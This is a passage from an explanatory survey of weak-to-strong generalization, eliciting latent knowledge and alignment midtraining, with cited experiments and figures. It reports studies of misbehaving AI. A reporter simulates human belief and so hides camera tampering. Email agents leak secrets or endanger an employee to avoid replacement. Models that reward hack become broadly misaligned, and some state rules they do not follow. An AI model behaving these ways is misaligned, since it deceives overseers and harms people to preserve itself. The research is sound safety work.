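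These models are now several generations old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. Researchers still use the three-step design, and much of the later work in this section builds on it.

### The supervisor's opinion as a rival concept

Weak labels always match what the supervisor would say, but they match the truth only when the supervisor is right. If the supervisor is wrong 30% of the time, the truth matches about 7,000 of 10,000 weak labels, and "what the supervisor would say" matches all 10,000. The intended concept is therefore outside the version space, the set of concepts that fit every label. Another 10,000 labels from the same supervisor would add about 3,000 more mismatches with the truth and none with what the supervisor would say.

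*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the same problem with people as the supervisors. In its example, a model predicts what a set of cameras will show, and a program searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras, so the footage would look good whatever happened.

In the standard version of the story, the cameras guard a diamond and people want to know whether it is still there. They train a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions. Their training data consists of situations in which a person watched the footage and gave an answer. At least two reporters fit this data:

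- The *direct translator* reads off what the predictor has worked out about the diamond.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would say after watching the footage.

If people label only situations they can judge, the two reporters always give the same answers, so the labels can't separate them. If the data includes a theft with convincing fake footage, the reporters give different answers, but the person labels that case "still there", which rules out the reporter that answered correctly. With more time or better tools, people could label more cases correctly, but a reporter could then simulate a person who has them.

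Another approach is to look for a difference between honest reporters and human simulators that doesn't depend on labels. Many internal states of the predictor can lead to the same footage, so one proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A human simulator could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the footage. Its answers would then vary a great deal without reliably describing the diamond.

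The Alignment Research Center wrote in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that it could describe such a failure for every training strategy it had thought of so far. This is a worst-case claim, and the centre added that these situations may or may not come up in practice.

Burns and colleagues built a simple case where the failure does occur. They added "I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect" to every question, always matching the supervisor's label, so the student could fit the labels perfectly by copying one word. The average share of the gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2% with ordinary fine-tuning, and from around 80% to about 5% with the confidence loss.

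### Mistakes that a student doesn't copy

Without the added sentence, the students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes, but far from all. Larger students copied fewer, although they had more capacity to imitate. With the confidence loss, a few students agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels they had trained on.

Bayes' rule, which explained the number game, also suggests why this can happen. The weak labels could either follow the truth with random errors 30% of the time or follow the supervisor's rule exactly. Under the first explanation, each label takes 0.88 bits on average to encode, because the errors are unpredictable. Under the second, the labels need no extra bits, but the rule has to include the supervisor's mistakes. If describing that rule takes 1,000 bits more than describing the truth, it becomes the better explanation after about 1,135 labels.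 With fewer labels, an ideal learner would still prefer the truth.

If the supervisor's mistakes are random, an ideal Bayesian learner never comes to favor the supervisor's rule over the intended concept, because a list of the mistakes grows as fast as the number of labels. The learner favors the supervisor's rule almost at once if the mistake is easy to describe, such as getting every long question wrong. This calculation shows only the direction of the effect, because a neural network isn't an ideal Bayesian learner and nobody knows how many bits it would take to describe a real supervisor's mistakes.

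Burns and colleagues tested this by making sets of labels that were all equally accurate but wrong in different places. How much of the gap the students recovered varied greatly between the sets. When they reversed the labels of the longest questions, students learned the mistakes quickly. When they reversed labels at random, students often kept improving throughout training, because only the correct labels had a pattern to learn.

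The number of labels also mattered in the way the calculation suggests. On chatbot replies, students with much weaker supervisors often improved at first, then started getting worse well before completing one pass through the training data. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited weak labels, ordinary fine-tuning should make the student imitate its supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

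Imitation was probably less of a problem in this experiment than it would be with human supervisors, for two reasons. The students had not trained on text by their supervisors, whereas a model trained on human text has had a lot of practice at predicting what people say. The students' pretraining text also probably contained many of the correct answers. The photograph test avoids this second difficulty, because its students had never trained on any labels before AlexNet's.

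### What pretraining has to supply

A student can prefer the truth over the supervisor's rule only if the truth is already easy for it to represent. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, work this out for a small neural network that learns to score inputs. The correct score is a sum over several tasks:

r(x) = r₁(θ₁·x) + r₂(θ₂·x) + … + r_K(θ_K·x).

Each input x is a list of d numbers. Each task depends on the input only through a weighted sum θ·x, so learning a task mostly means finding the direction θ. Awano and Suzuki assume that pretraining has narrowed down each direction to a space of s dimensions, with s much smaller than d, but hasn't found the direction itself. They make several other assumptions:

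- The supervisor specialises in one task and already does it almost correctly.
- The student generates the inputs for the supervisor to label, and nearly all of them lie in the space that matters for that task.
- A program transforms the supervisor's scores in a way that makes the direction easier to detect.
- The score for the task is the same for a weighted sum and its negative.

Under these assumptions, the number of weak labels the student needs grows as s^(3/2), apart from logarithmic factors, and doesn't depend on d. One simulation used d = 1,024 and s = 128, which makes s^(3/2) about 1,450. After 10,000 weak labels, the student's neurons that met the theorem's starting conditions had an alignment of about 0.95 with the right direction, where 1 is perfect.

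Awano and Suzuki compare this with ordinary fine-tuning of the same student on correct scores for random inputs. By their theory, ordinary fine-tuning needs around 100 million labels for the simulated task, and 20 million proved too few. The apparent advantage of weak labels over correct ones, a factor of thousands, comes from choosing relevant inputs and transforming the scores. Correct labels on the same inputs would work at least as well, since a perfect supervisor also satisfies the assumptions.

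The theorem also doesn't show a student correcting its supervisor, because the supervisor's error limits how closely the student can approach the right direction. Awano and Suzuki say the student surpasses the supervisor because it learns the task while keeping other skills the supervisor never had. In their simulation, ordinary fine-tuning damaged those skills. This result is useful, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4 also beat its supervisors at the tasks they had been trained for.

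Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a similar problem with a single direction to find. If D is the distance between the student's direction and the correct one, they prove that near the correct direction the average training step has a pull towards it of at least

μD² − φD.

The constant μ measures how strongly correct labels would pull, and φ is an upper bound on how much the supervisor's bias can distort that pull. The expression is positive only while D is greater than φ/μ. If μ is 1 and φ is 0.2, the guarantee ends at a distance of 0.2, however many weak labels the student gets. Halving φ would halve that distance.

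The guarantee applies only if pretraining has already brought the student close enough to the correct direction. Yao and colleagues prove it for starting points within a limit of 0.6 to 6.1 degrees, depending on the type of network, though in simulations up to about 50 degrees could be enough. In their setting, a student that starts in a random direction learns almost nothing, even from correct labels, if the number of labels grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions.

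They also tested hundreds of checkpoints, which are copies of language models saved at different stages of pretraining. Students from early checkpoints failed to beat their supervisors, and the shift to success at later checkpoints was fairly sudden. Success correlated with how far a model represented concepts as directions in its activations, which linear probes also rely on. This correlation doesn't show that such directions cause the success, since many other things improve during pretraining.

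### Different mixtures of birds and backgrounds

A supervisor's bias often comes from a spurious feature in its training data. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) study what happens when a supervisor trained on one mixture of birds and backgrounds labels images that have a different mixture.

Let a be the share of mismatched images in the supervisor's training data, and b the share among the images it labels for the student. The theorems cover a simplified task in which models predict a number. The formulas are simplest if the student has unlimited weak labels, half the test images are mismatched, and the two models represent backgrounds in unrelated ways. Apart from a common factor, the errors are then

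supervisor: p + (0.5 − a)² m

student: 1 + (b − a)² m.

Here p is at least 2 and grows with the complexity of the supervisor's representation of backgrounds, and m measures how clearly that representation separates matched from mismatched images.

If p = 3, m = 50 and a = 0.4, the supervisor's error is 3 + 0.01 × 50 = 3.5. If 40% of the student's images are mismatched too, the student's error is 1. If 10% are mismatched, its error is 1 + 0.09 × 50 = 5.5, so the student does worse than its supervisor even with unlimited labels. With these shares, the student does worse whenever m is more than 12.5(p − 1).

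More surprisingly, when a supervisor has seen few mismatched images, giving its student a balanced set of images makes the student's advantage smaller. Mismatched images with correct labels are evidence against the background rule. But this supervisor relies on the background, so many of its labels for those images probably support the wrong rule.

Liu and colleagues found the same pattern on Waterbirds and three other image collections, using pairs of pretrained networks and training only the last layer of each. As the students' own images became more balanced, their gains grew if the supervisor had learned from balanced data and shrank if it had learned from the original, unbalanced data.

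The remedy is to train the student a second time, using only the images on which it is most confident. The second round also uses a loss that limits the harm from wrong labels. If the student gives a label a probability of 1%, the usual loss is 4.6, but the strongest version of the new loss is 0.99, so a few such labels can't dominate the training.

This selection improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. On Waterbirds, the average relative improvement was 7% in overall accuracy and 21% in worst-group accuracy. The method does not require background labels. With an unbalanced supervisor and balanced student images, the selection removed a larger share of the mismatched images, which brought the student's mixture closer to the supervisor's, in line with the theory's recommendation. The method would help less if the student were confidently wrong, because the selection would then keep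 images the student had misclassified.

### What a weak label is worth

The number of weak labels needed to replace one correct label depends mostly on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. If a supervisor gets 30% of yes/no labels wrong at random, each label carries 0.12 bits, so about eight weak labels can replace one correct label. If the mistakes follow a rule that the student can learn, no number of weak labels will distinguish the intended concept from the supervisor's version of it. But at the same 30% error rate, nine correct labels on random questions have a 96% chance of including at least one that the supervisor would get wrong.

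In the experiments of Burns and colleagues, prompting the largest models with five correctly labelled examples worked about as well on many tasks as fine-tuning them on a whole training set of correct labels. Five examples with weak labels did worse than five with correct ones, but for the largest students they matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on all the weak labels. So on average, five correct labels in a prompt helped these students more than ordinary fine-tuning on the entire weakly labelled set. The prompts also described each task in words, so the labels weren't the only source of information. Fine-tuning on weak labels with the confidence loss generally did better than prompting with five weak examples.

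Fine-tuning a model on weak labels can also make a probe trained on correct labels more accurate. On some of the language tasks, a linear probe trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% when the whole model was fine-tuned on them. When Burns and colleagues fine-tuned the model on weak labels before training the probe on correct ones, the probe reached 78%. The weak labels had made the intended concept easier to read from the activations, although the model's own answers were less accurate than the probe's. This resembles last-layer retraining on the bird photographs. The experiment doesn't show how few correct labels the probe would need.

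Another approach is to keep only the weak labels that are likely to be right. Burns and colleagues tried keeping the 5% to 20% that the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when about 60% of the weak labels were correct, but not when 70% to 80% were.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, had more success with a small network that reads the supervisor's activations and estimates the probability that its label is correct. They trained this network, the *trust function*, on one set of multiple-choice questions with known answers, then used it on other sets. The student trained on the labels with the highest scores. The supervisors in this table were the smallest models of each family, which were right 43.1% of the time (OLMo2) and 52.6% of the time (Qwen3):

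| Student | No training | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Equally many correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 65.1% | 69.3% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
| OLMo2-13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0% | 78.5% | 80.0% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |

A trusted weak label was therefore nearly as useful as a correct one. Trusted labels gave significantly better results than correct labels for one of the eight students, significantly worse results for two, and no significant difference for the other five.

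The trust function still needed correct labels from another dataset to learn which weak labels to trust. About 98% of the labels it trusted for the Qwen3 students were correct, so those students trained on almost the same information as the comparison group. This approach reduces the need for new labels if correct labels are plentiful for one set of questions and scarce for another of the same kind. The trust function became less reliable when Uzunoğlu and colleagues moved it to a different kind of task, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess.

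On mathematical problems, label accuracy had a limited effect. The supervisor that provided the labels solved 4.3% of the test problems, and about 69% of its trusted labels were correct. A student that solved 10.9% before training reached 22.0% with trusted labels, 22.9% with correct labels and 19.6% with randomly chosen weak labels. Much of the improvement may have come from practice at the task, as with the random labels in the tests by Shrivastava and colleagues.

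### Choosing supervisors by what the student inherits

The most accurate supervisor available isn't always the best teacher. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers how a student with 60% accuracy could reach 75% after training on labels from a supervisor with 70% accuracy. One explanation is that each can correctly answer some questions that the other can't. If their errors are independent, at least one of them is right on 88% of the questions, compared with 70% if the student is right only where the supervisor is too.

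*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) analyzes a student that learns only a final layer on top of a fixed network. The student inherits only the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent. Suppose one supervisor has a squared error of 10, of which the student can represent 1, and another has a squared error of 4, all of which the student can represent. The student inherits an error of 1 from the first and 4 from the second, so the less accurate supervisor is the better teacher.

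Unlabelled data can't always show which supervisor to choose, even in unlimited amounts. Li and Cai give an example in which each input consists of three coin flips u, z and v, each either 1 or −1. Two supervisors predict

2u + z + v and −2u + z − v.

The student can represent u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z from the first supervisor and −2u + z from the second. The correct answer is u/2 + v in one possible world and −(u/2 + v) in the other. The inputs, the supervisors' predictions and the trained students are the same in both worlds.

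In the first world, the first supervisor has an average squared error of 3.25 and its student has 4.25, so the student is less accurate than its supervisor. In the second world, the errors are 11.25 and 8.25, so the student is more accurate. The best combination of the two supervisors gives the first a weight of 5/8 and the second 3/8 in the first world, and the weights are reversed in the second world.

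Reversing the sign of the correct answer is a symmetry, like swapping the names of two piles of pictures. One accurate label is enough to break it, because u/2 + v is never zero, so its sign is always opposite in the other world.

With more supervisors and noisy labels, one correct label isn't enough. Li and Cai prove that the number of correct labels needed to choose the weights depends on how many directions the unlabelled data leaves undetermined. With m supervisors there are at most m − 1 such directions, however large the student's network is. Knowing how the supervisors were trained can reduce the number further.

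These results apply only when the student's predictions change in proportion to the labels, so they do not cover full fine-tuning of a language model. Within that limit, Li and Cai also show that combining correct labels with weak supervisors can beat every method that uses the correct labels alone. This holds if the correct labels are few relative to the complexity of the task and some mixture of the supervisors already captures most of the right answer.

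## Cheese preferences that fit two sets of values

A label shows which answer people want but not why they want it. An assistant that prefers cream cheese to Brie might value things that are cheap and easy to find, or it might value things associated with America. It might have no wider values, only tastes in cheese. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested whether written explanations could determine which of these possibilities was true when the examples couldn't.

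A *Model Spec* is a document in which a developer describes how a language model should behave. Li and colleagues wrote two specs that contained the same cheese preferences. One explained them by affordability and the other by attachment to America. The experiment had three steps:

1. From each spec they generated a collection of synthetic documents discussing its contents, and they trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each collection. This stage is called *midtraining* because it comes after pretraining and before fine-tuning.
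2. They fine-tuned both copies on the same *demonstrations*, which were short chats in which an assistant states a preference about cheese. The published set has 5,129 of them, and none gives a reason.
3. They tested both copies on subjects other than cheese.

The copy trained on documents about affordability consistently preferred the more affordable items in art, transportation and fashion. The copy trained on documents about America agreed more often with pro-America positions on economic and cultural questions. Both results are averages over four training runs. Copies trained on the documents without the cheese chats generalised less well, and the cheese chats alone didn't favour either value. The two values were tested separately, so the results don't directly show how either copy would choose between a cheap foreign product and an expensive American one.

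The pro-America half of the published *Model Spec Midtraining* data has 6,400 documents. They include a product review of a Californian Monterey Jack, a podcast transcript and a newsletter for cheese importers. About 1,600 cover what makes a cheese American, and another 1,400 cover the nationalist philosophy behind the preferences. All 6,400 describe an assistant called Llama, but the model learns that it is Llama only afterwards, when it learns to chat.

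### Why the model needed both stages

Li and colleagues propose that the documents teach a model what the spec asks for and why, and that the demonstrations then teach it to act that way. In the terms of the number game, the documents change the prior. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the demonstrations = odds before × P(demonstrations | affordability) / P(demonstrations | America).

The cheese chats fit both values equally well, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The odds remain what they were after the documents, whether there are 50 chats or 5,000. Both values are still in the version space, and only the model's inductive bias has changed.

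The chats probably helped because they count against a third possibility, that the model goes on behaving like an ordinary assistant. Suppose that after the affordability documents, a model gives 10% probability to acting on affordability, 1% to acting on attachment to America, and 89% to acting like an ordinary assistant. Suppose also that an ordinary assistant would give each demonstrated answer half the time, while a model acting on either value always would. Ten demonstrations then reduce the ordinary assistant's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the three probabilities become about 90%, 9% and 1%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how demonstrations that can't separate the two values can still make the model more likely to act on the one that the documents favoured.

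An assistant with cheese preferences but no wider values would also give every demonstrated answer. Cheese chats provide no evidence against this possibility, however many there are, so the documents have to make it less likely too.

### The price of fewer demonstrations

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a safety problem. In the tests, a model works as a company's email agent and encounters information that the company may replace it. It can try to prevent this through harmful actions, such as leaking company secrets or endangering an employee. The demonstrations were ordinary conversations with one question and one answer, so they fit "behave well in conversations" and "behave well when your own replacement is at stake" equally well.

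The spec for this test explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why "the end justifies the means" is a poor guide for a model that knows little about its situation. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Before training, Qwen2.5-32B acted harmfully in 68% of cases and Qwen3-32B in 54%. After training on both documents and demonstrations, the rates were 5% and 7%. Training on demonstrations with written reasoning, but without the documents, lowered the rates to 48% and 14%.

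Li and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents fixed at 41 million *tokens*, the word fragments that language models process. With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations to get similar results than without them. Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times fewer, or 10 times fewer if the demonstrations included reasoning. Li and colleagues did only one training run for each setting.

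The whole range spans a factor of only 64, so a 60-fold saving is close to the largest the experiment could have detected, and the documents saved at most about 79,000 demonstrations. Each demonstration saved therefore took at least 520 tokens of documents. A question and its answer can easily be that long, so the total amount of training text may not have fallen much.

The saving also disappeared when Qwen3-32B was trained on enough demonstrations that included reasoning, since it then reached nearly zero harmful actions without the documents. Li and colleagues say this might mean that the method adds little to heavy reasoning training, though the test can't show a difference when scores are near zero with or without the method.

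### Whether an explanation replaces labels

Choosing between affordability and America takes one bit of information. A sentence in a spec can supply it, just as an instruction could tell a household robot which features matter. A demonstration could too, such as one in which the assistant prefers a cheap Danish cheese to an expensive one from Vermont, but the experiment deliberately left these out. So the spec replaced a label, but one that somebody could have written in a few seconds.

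Explanations would help much more where nobody can write an example that decides between the concepts. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested a case like this in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. The dispatcher can choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter whose rules never mention price. The documents covered all seven of the charter's clauses, but the demonstrations used only five.

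All the models learned the five demonstrated clauses, including models that had read only unrelated documents. The charter documents raised compliance with the other two clauses from 19% to 53% for GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, and from 26% to 37% for Gemma 3 27B, but both models still broke those clauses about half the time or more.

Some of that gain came from examples inside the documents. Many showed a dispatcher applying the charter to a particular case. When Baines and colleagues replaced the worked examples of the two undemonstrated clauses with the same amount of general description, the gain shrank for both models. The cheese documents also contain such examples, including reviews and conversations in which Llama recommends a cheese, so they are partly labels in another format.

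In a second test by Baines and colleagues, the documents described eight rules of an imaginary programming language called "Python 4", and the demonstrations used four of them. Fine-tuning made the models follow the four demonstrated rules more often and the other four less often. The demonstrations may have taught the models that the missing rules didn't apply. The size principle would suggest this if the demonstrations were a fair sample of correct programs.

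Li and colleagues found some evidence that explaining rules can work better than adding more of them. They lengthened a five-rule spec in two ways, either by explaining the values behind each rule or by adding more detailed rules. The two longer specs were equal in length, and the amount of training text was the same for all three. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour, but the explanations did more to stop models from misusing a safety rule to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with the original rules, 12% with extra rules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

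An explanation is therefore best understood as supervision that people can write more compactly. The 41 million tokens came from a spec that people could write and check, and a language model can also generate demonstrations from the same spec. In either case, people mainly contribute the spec.

### 164 demonstrations against 190 million tokens

Baines and colleagues found the same pattern as in the cheese experiment with a different pair of goals. They trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about either the charter or profit, then fine-tuned both on 8,192 demonstrations in which the cheapest crew was also the one the charter required. When the two goals later conflicted, the charter copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit copy chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

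They then replaced 164 of the demonstrations (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite goal. The charter copy now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit copy chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

Baines and colleagues call this surprising, and relative to the amount of text it is. But only 164 of the 8,192 demonstrations bear on the choice between the two goals, and all 164 favour the same one. If an ideal learner expects one demonstration in ten to be a mistake, each conflicting demonstration multiplies the odds in favour of the opposite goal by 9, and five multiply them by about 59,000. By that standard, 164 is far more than enough, and the profit copy changed less than it should have.

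A small number of disambiguating demonstrations can outweigh a very large collection of documents. This is encouraging for anyone who can write such demonstrations, but it also means that documents may not protect a model from careless labels. In real training data, 2% of examples could easily reward the wrong goal, and they might all reward the same one.

Asking the model about its goals wouldn't reveal the change. In ordinary chats, the charter copy with the 164 replacements discussed and endorsed the charter about as often as the copy without them. A model's stated rule can be a poor guide to its behaviour, as with the rules that language models stated for labelled items.

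### When the effect fades

The method of fine-tuning also matters. Baines and colleagues gave Gemma-4-26B-A4B the charter documents and then trained it on ambiguous assignments in two ways. After training on demonstrations, it followed the charter 34 percentage points more often than a copy that hadn't been given the documents. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and both copies mostly chose the cheapest crew. A version that could reason before answering sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

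OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a larger test with a different kind of document. The test used three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that choose to behave well, another trained on the same number of documents about AIs that choose to behave badly, and the third trained on neither set. All three then went through the same reasoning training.

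On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copies ranked as expected, with the "good AI" copy first and the "bad AI" copy, which had read about badly behaved AIs, last. These two copies scored about the same on five of seven sets of chat tests, and the "bad AI" copy did better on one of the other two. On tests in which the models acted as agents, the average scores of all three copies did not differ significantly.

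This is good evidence that midtraining on stories about AIs can wear off, but it isn't a repeat of the cheese experiment:

| | Li and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the documents | The principles a model should follow, and the reasons for them | Fictional AIs choosing good or bad actions |
| Amount | 41 million tokens in the safety test | About 340 million tokens |
| Next stage | Demonstrations of the intended behaviour | Training on maths, coding and other reasoning, with no safety training |

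The third row matters most. According to Li and colleagues, documents influence how a model interprets later demonstrations, but OpenAI's models had no demonstrations of good behaviour to interpret. OpenAI left out safety training to measure the documents' effect separately, and it remains interested in other kinds of midtraining, including documents about a model's spec. However, Li and colleagues didn't test whether their effect would survive reasoning training on this scale.

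Unrelated training can also remove the effect in small models. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that linked being a good assistant with compassion for animals. The trained model scored 77% on their test of moral reasoning about animals, compared with 40% for a copy trained on questions and answers with similar content. Fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples eliminated this advantage. The original comparison was uneven because the documents supplied 27 times as many relevant tokens as the answers did.

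### Associations that the model already has

The cheese experiment may have been an easy case, because a base model probably doesn't strongly associate liking cream cheese with any one set of values. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) examines a case where the model already favours one interpretation. Models that learn to *reward hack*, for instance by passing a coding test without solving the problem, can start to misbehave in unrelated ways. One explanation is that they already associate cheating with being a bad AI. If a prompt during training says that cheating is acceptable in this case, the wider misbehaviour mostly doesn't appear.

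Jose and Stastny tried to get the same result by training Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in tests. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even under hostile questioning. But once it learned to cheat in reinforcement learning, it became more misaligned than a model that had not been trained on the documents. Its scores on a combined measure of misbehaviour ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. A short prompt had worked, but it was present throughout the training.

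In a control experiment, the documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical positions that the model had not associated with it before. Models that then learned to cheat adopted those positions. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association but may be unable to override an old one. In Bayesian terms, an old association is a strong prior, and reversing it may take much more evidence than deciding between two equally likely options. That doesn't explain why the documents meant to break the link between cheating and misbehaviour made things worse. Jose and Stastny suggest that those documents may have strengthened the link.

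### Gemini 3 Flash

Most of these experiments used models well behind the best of their time. Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team tried a similar method on Gemini 3 Flash, using documents about Gemini's good traits and chats that demonstrated them. The chats improved results on all four of the team's alignment tests, which were deliberately unlike the training data. The documents improved results on most of the tests, and using both often worked better than using either alone.

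The documents were also much harder to get right. The team spent weeks without a positive result and often damaged the model's other abilities. Early versions of the model could list the intended traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. The team didn't test demonstrations that fit two named values. Its results therefore show that documents can help a stronger model, but not that they determine which of two such values a model learns.

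The team wrote chats to teach the model to ask for clarification when a question was unclear. The model reasonably asked for clarification in every chat, so the chats also fit the rule "always ask for clarification," and the model began asking what people meant by "What is 1+1?" A few clear questions with direct answers would have counted against that rule.

The team looked for such patterns before training by having a language model read batches of the data, list recurring features and count how often each occurred. This gives people a list of possible rivals they might not have thought of, but doesn't show which ones matter. In one test, the team suspected that too many answers opened by validating the user's feelings, and that this led the model to go along with users' delusions. Removing those answers from the data reduced such openings from 26% to 20%, but had no clear effect on how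 often the model confirmed delusions.

### Predicting which other values will change

It would help to know before training which unintended values a set of demonstrations is likely to strengthen. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, studied this for 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. They fine-tuned four base models on one value at a time, using 5,000 generated prompts per value. For 49 values, they also trained separate copies on 4,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

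They then measured how training on one value changed a model's support for the others, using 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. If support for a value goes from a to a′, the score is

(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if support rises, and (a′ − a) / a if it falls.

A rise from 60% to 70% closes a quarter of the remaining gap and scores 0.25. A fall from 60% to 45% scores −0.25.

The best predictions came from the models' activations before this training. For each value, Liu and colleagues calculated the average difference between a model's activations on answers that supported the value and on answers that opposed it. This difference gives a direction for the value. If two values have similar directions, training on one should strengthen the other. They compared the predicted and actual orders using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders match perfectly and 0 if they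 are unrelated. It was 0.45, while a method based on the values' written descriptions scored 0.05.

Similarity is the same in both directions, but training on honesty may affect kindness more than training on kindness affects honesty, so the highest possible correlation was about 0.89. A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the ranks. That is enough to suggest which side effects to check first, but the rest still need checking. The near-zero result for descriptions means people can't find the likely side effects just by looking for values that sound alike.

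The method predicts how one whole value affects another, but it doesn't show which demonstrations to add, and two demonstrations of the same value can differ greatly in which rivals they rule out. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether adding demonstrations based on these predictions would change what a model learned, but a developer could use their tools to do so. The developer would find the values with the highest predicted side effects, generate scenarios in which each conflicts with the intended value, and add demonstrations for those scenarios. One of the methods they compared also estimates how each pair of answers would shift the model's activations. They averaged these estimates over all the pairs for a value, but the separate estimates might help in choosing individual demonstrations.

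Rival values that are very similar would still be a problem. Liu and colleagues left out 116 of the 2,145 pairs of values because the two values' descriptions were so similar that it was hard to write scenarios in which they conflict. A developer would have the same difficulty writing a demonstration that fits only one value in such a pair.

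## Classifiers built from one person's or one team's labels

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers knew the right answers before they started. But for some concepts, the right answers are whatever a particular person or organisation would give. A sushi chef and a student may disagree about whether a tuna sandwich counts as gourmet, and an advertising company decides for itself which ads its policy forbids. A pretrained model has mostly learned what other people mean by such words, so it can easily apply the common meaning instead of the intended one.

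### Gourmet tuna in 24 minutes

In *Agile Modeling* (2023), Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues describe a system that lets people with no programming skills train an image classifier for a concept of their own. It works as follows:

1. The user names the concept and adds phrases for what belongs to it and what doesn't. For "gourmet tuna", the user's phrases included "seared tuna" on one side and "canned tuna" and "tuna sandwich" on the other.
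2. A pretrained network that places pictures and text in the same space, such as CLIP, finds the 100 images closest to each phrase. The program picks 100 of all these images at random.
3. The user labels each one "yes" or "no".
4. The program trains a small network on top of the pretrained one, which stays fixed. Because most of these concepts are rare, it also adds 500,000 random images and labels them all "no".
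5. The program chooses 100 more images by active querying, as with the bird photographs, and retrains once the user has labelled them. This step happens five times.

Fourteen volunteers each built a classifier for a different concept, ranging from "pie chart" to "healthy dish". Each labelled 600 images, at under two seconds per image. The whole process took 24 minutes on average, including about 17 minutes of labelling.

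Stretcu and colleagues compared the results with *zero-shot* classifiers, which need no labels because they score each image by how close it is to the concept's name. These did about as well as a classifier trained on 100 labels. After five minutes, the users' classifiers were at least 3% better, and after 24 minutes they were 16% better. The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a classifier ranks the images the user accepts above those the user rejects.

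Replacing CLIP with a stronger pretrained network raised the average final score from 0.68 to 0.76 with the same number of labels. Both networks date from 2021, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the study's comparison with crowd workers is still more useful.

### 600 labels from the user or 3,000 from a crowd

The crowd workers labelled images for the same 14 concepts. They had instructions from the users, including notes on difficult cases the users had come across. Three workers judged each image, and the majority decided its label.

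Stretcu and colleagues called the seven concepts with the lowest zero-shot scores "hard" and the other seven "easy". For the hard concepts, 600 labels from the user gave better classifiers than 3,000 labels from the crowd, which took 9,000 judgments. For some easy concepts, such as hair colouring, the larger set of crowd labels gave better classifiers.

We would expect this if the crowd's mistakes are systematic, for instance if most workers count a stop sign on a poster. The user who defined the stop sign concept accepted only real stop signs in traffic, because a self-driving car shouldn't stop for a picture of one.

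There is only indirect evidence, though, that this depends on how subjective a concept is. A low zero-shot score can have other causes, and the hard group includes "astronaut" and "block tower", which seem fairly objective. The easiest concept was "arts and crafts", which people could easily disagree about. Stretcu and colleagues also found that classifiers trained on the users' 600 labels improved further when 500 labels from the crowd were added.

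### People who haven't settled on a concept

The next system, *Modeling Collaborator* (2024), used language models to replace most of the user's labelling. In *Agile Deliberation* (2025), Wang, Stretcu and colleagues questioned an assumption behind both systems, that users know from the start what they mean. They interviewed five professional content moderators, who typically refined their definitions by looking for borderline images and thinking about them.

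Their system first has a language model split the concept into smaller ones, which the user accepts or rejects. It then shows the user batches of borderline images, with each batch about a single question, such as whether a salad with a creamy dressing is still healthy. The user labels the images and can explain the labels. A language model then writes several revised definitions, and the system keeps the one that best reproduces all the labels so far. The classifier is a model that can read images and uses this definition as its prompt, so improving the definition improves the classifier.

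Nine people tried the system on one of two concepts. One was "healthy food" and the other was "paid to play", meaning images that promise unrealistic rewards for online entertainment. Each person also spent a session on the other concept, searching for borderline images and editing a prompt by hand. Wang and colleagues scored the classifiers by F1, as in the digit experiments:

| Concept | Method | Zero-shot | Modeling Collaborator | After the session |
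|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to play | Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
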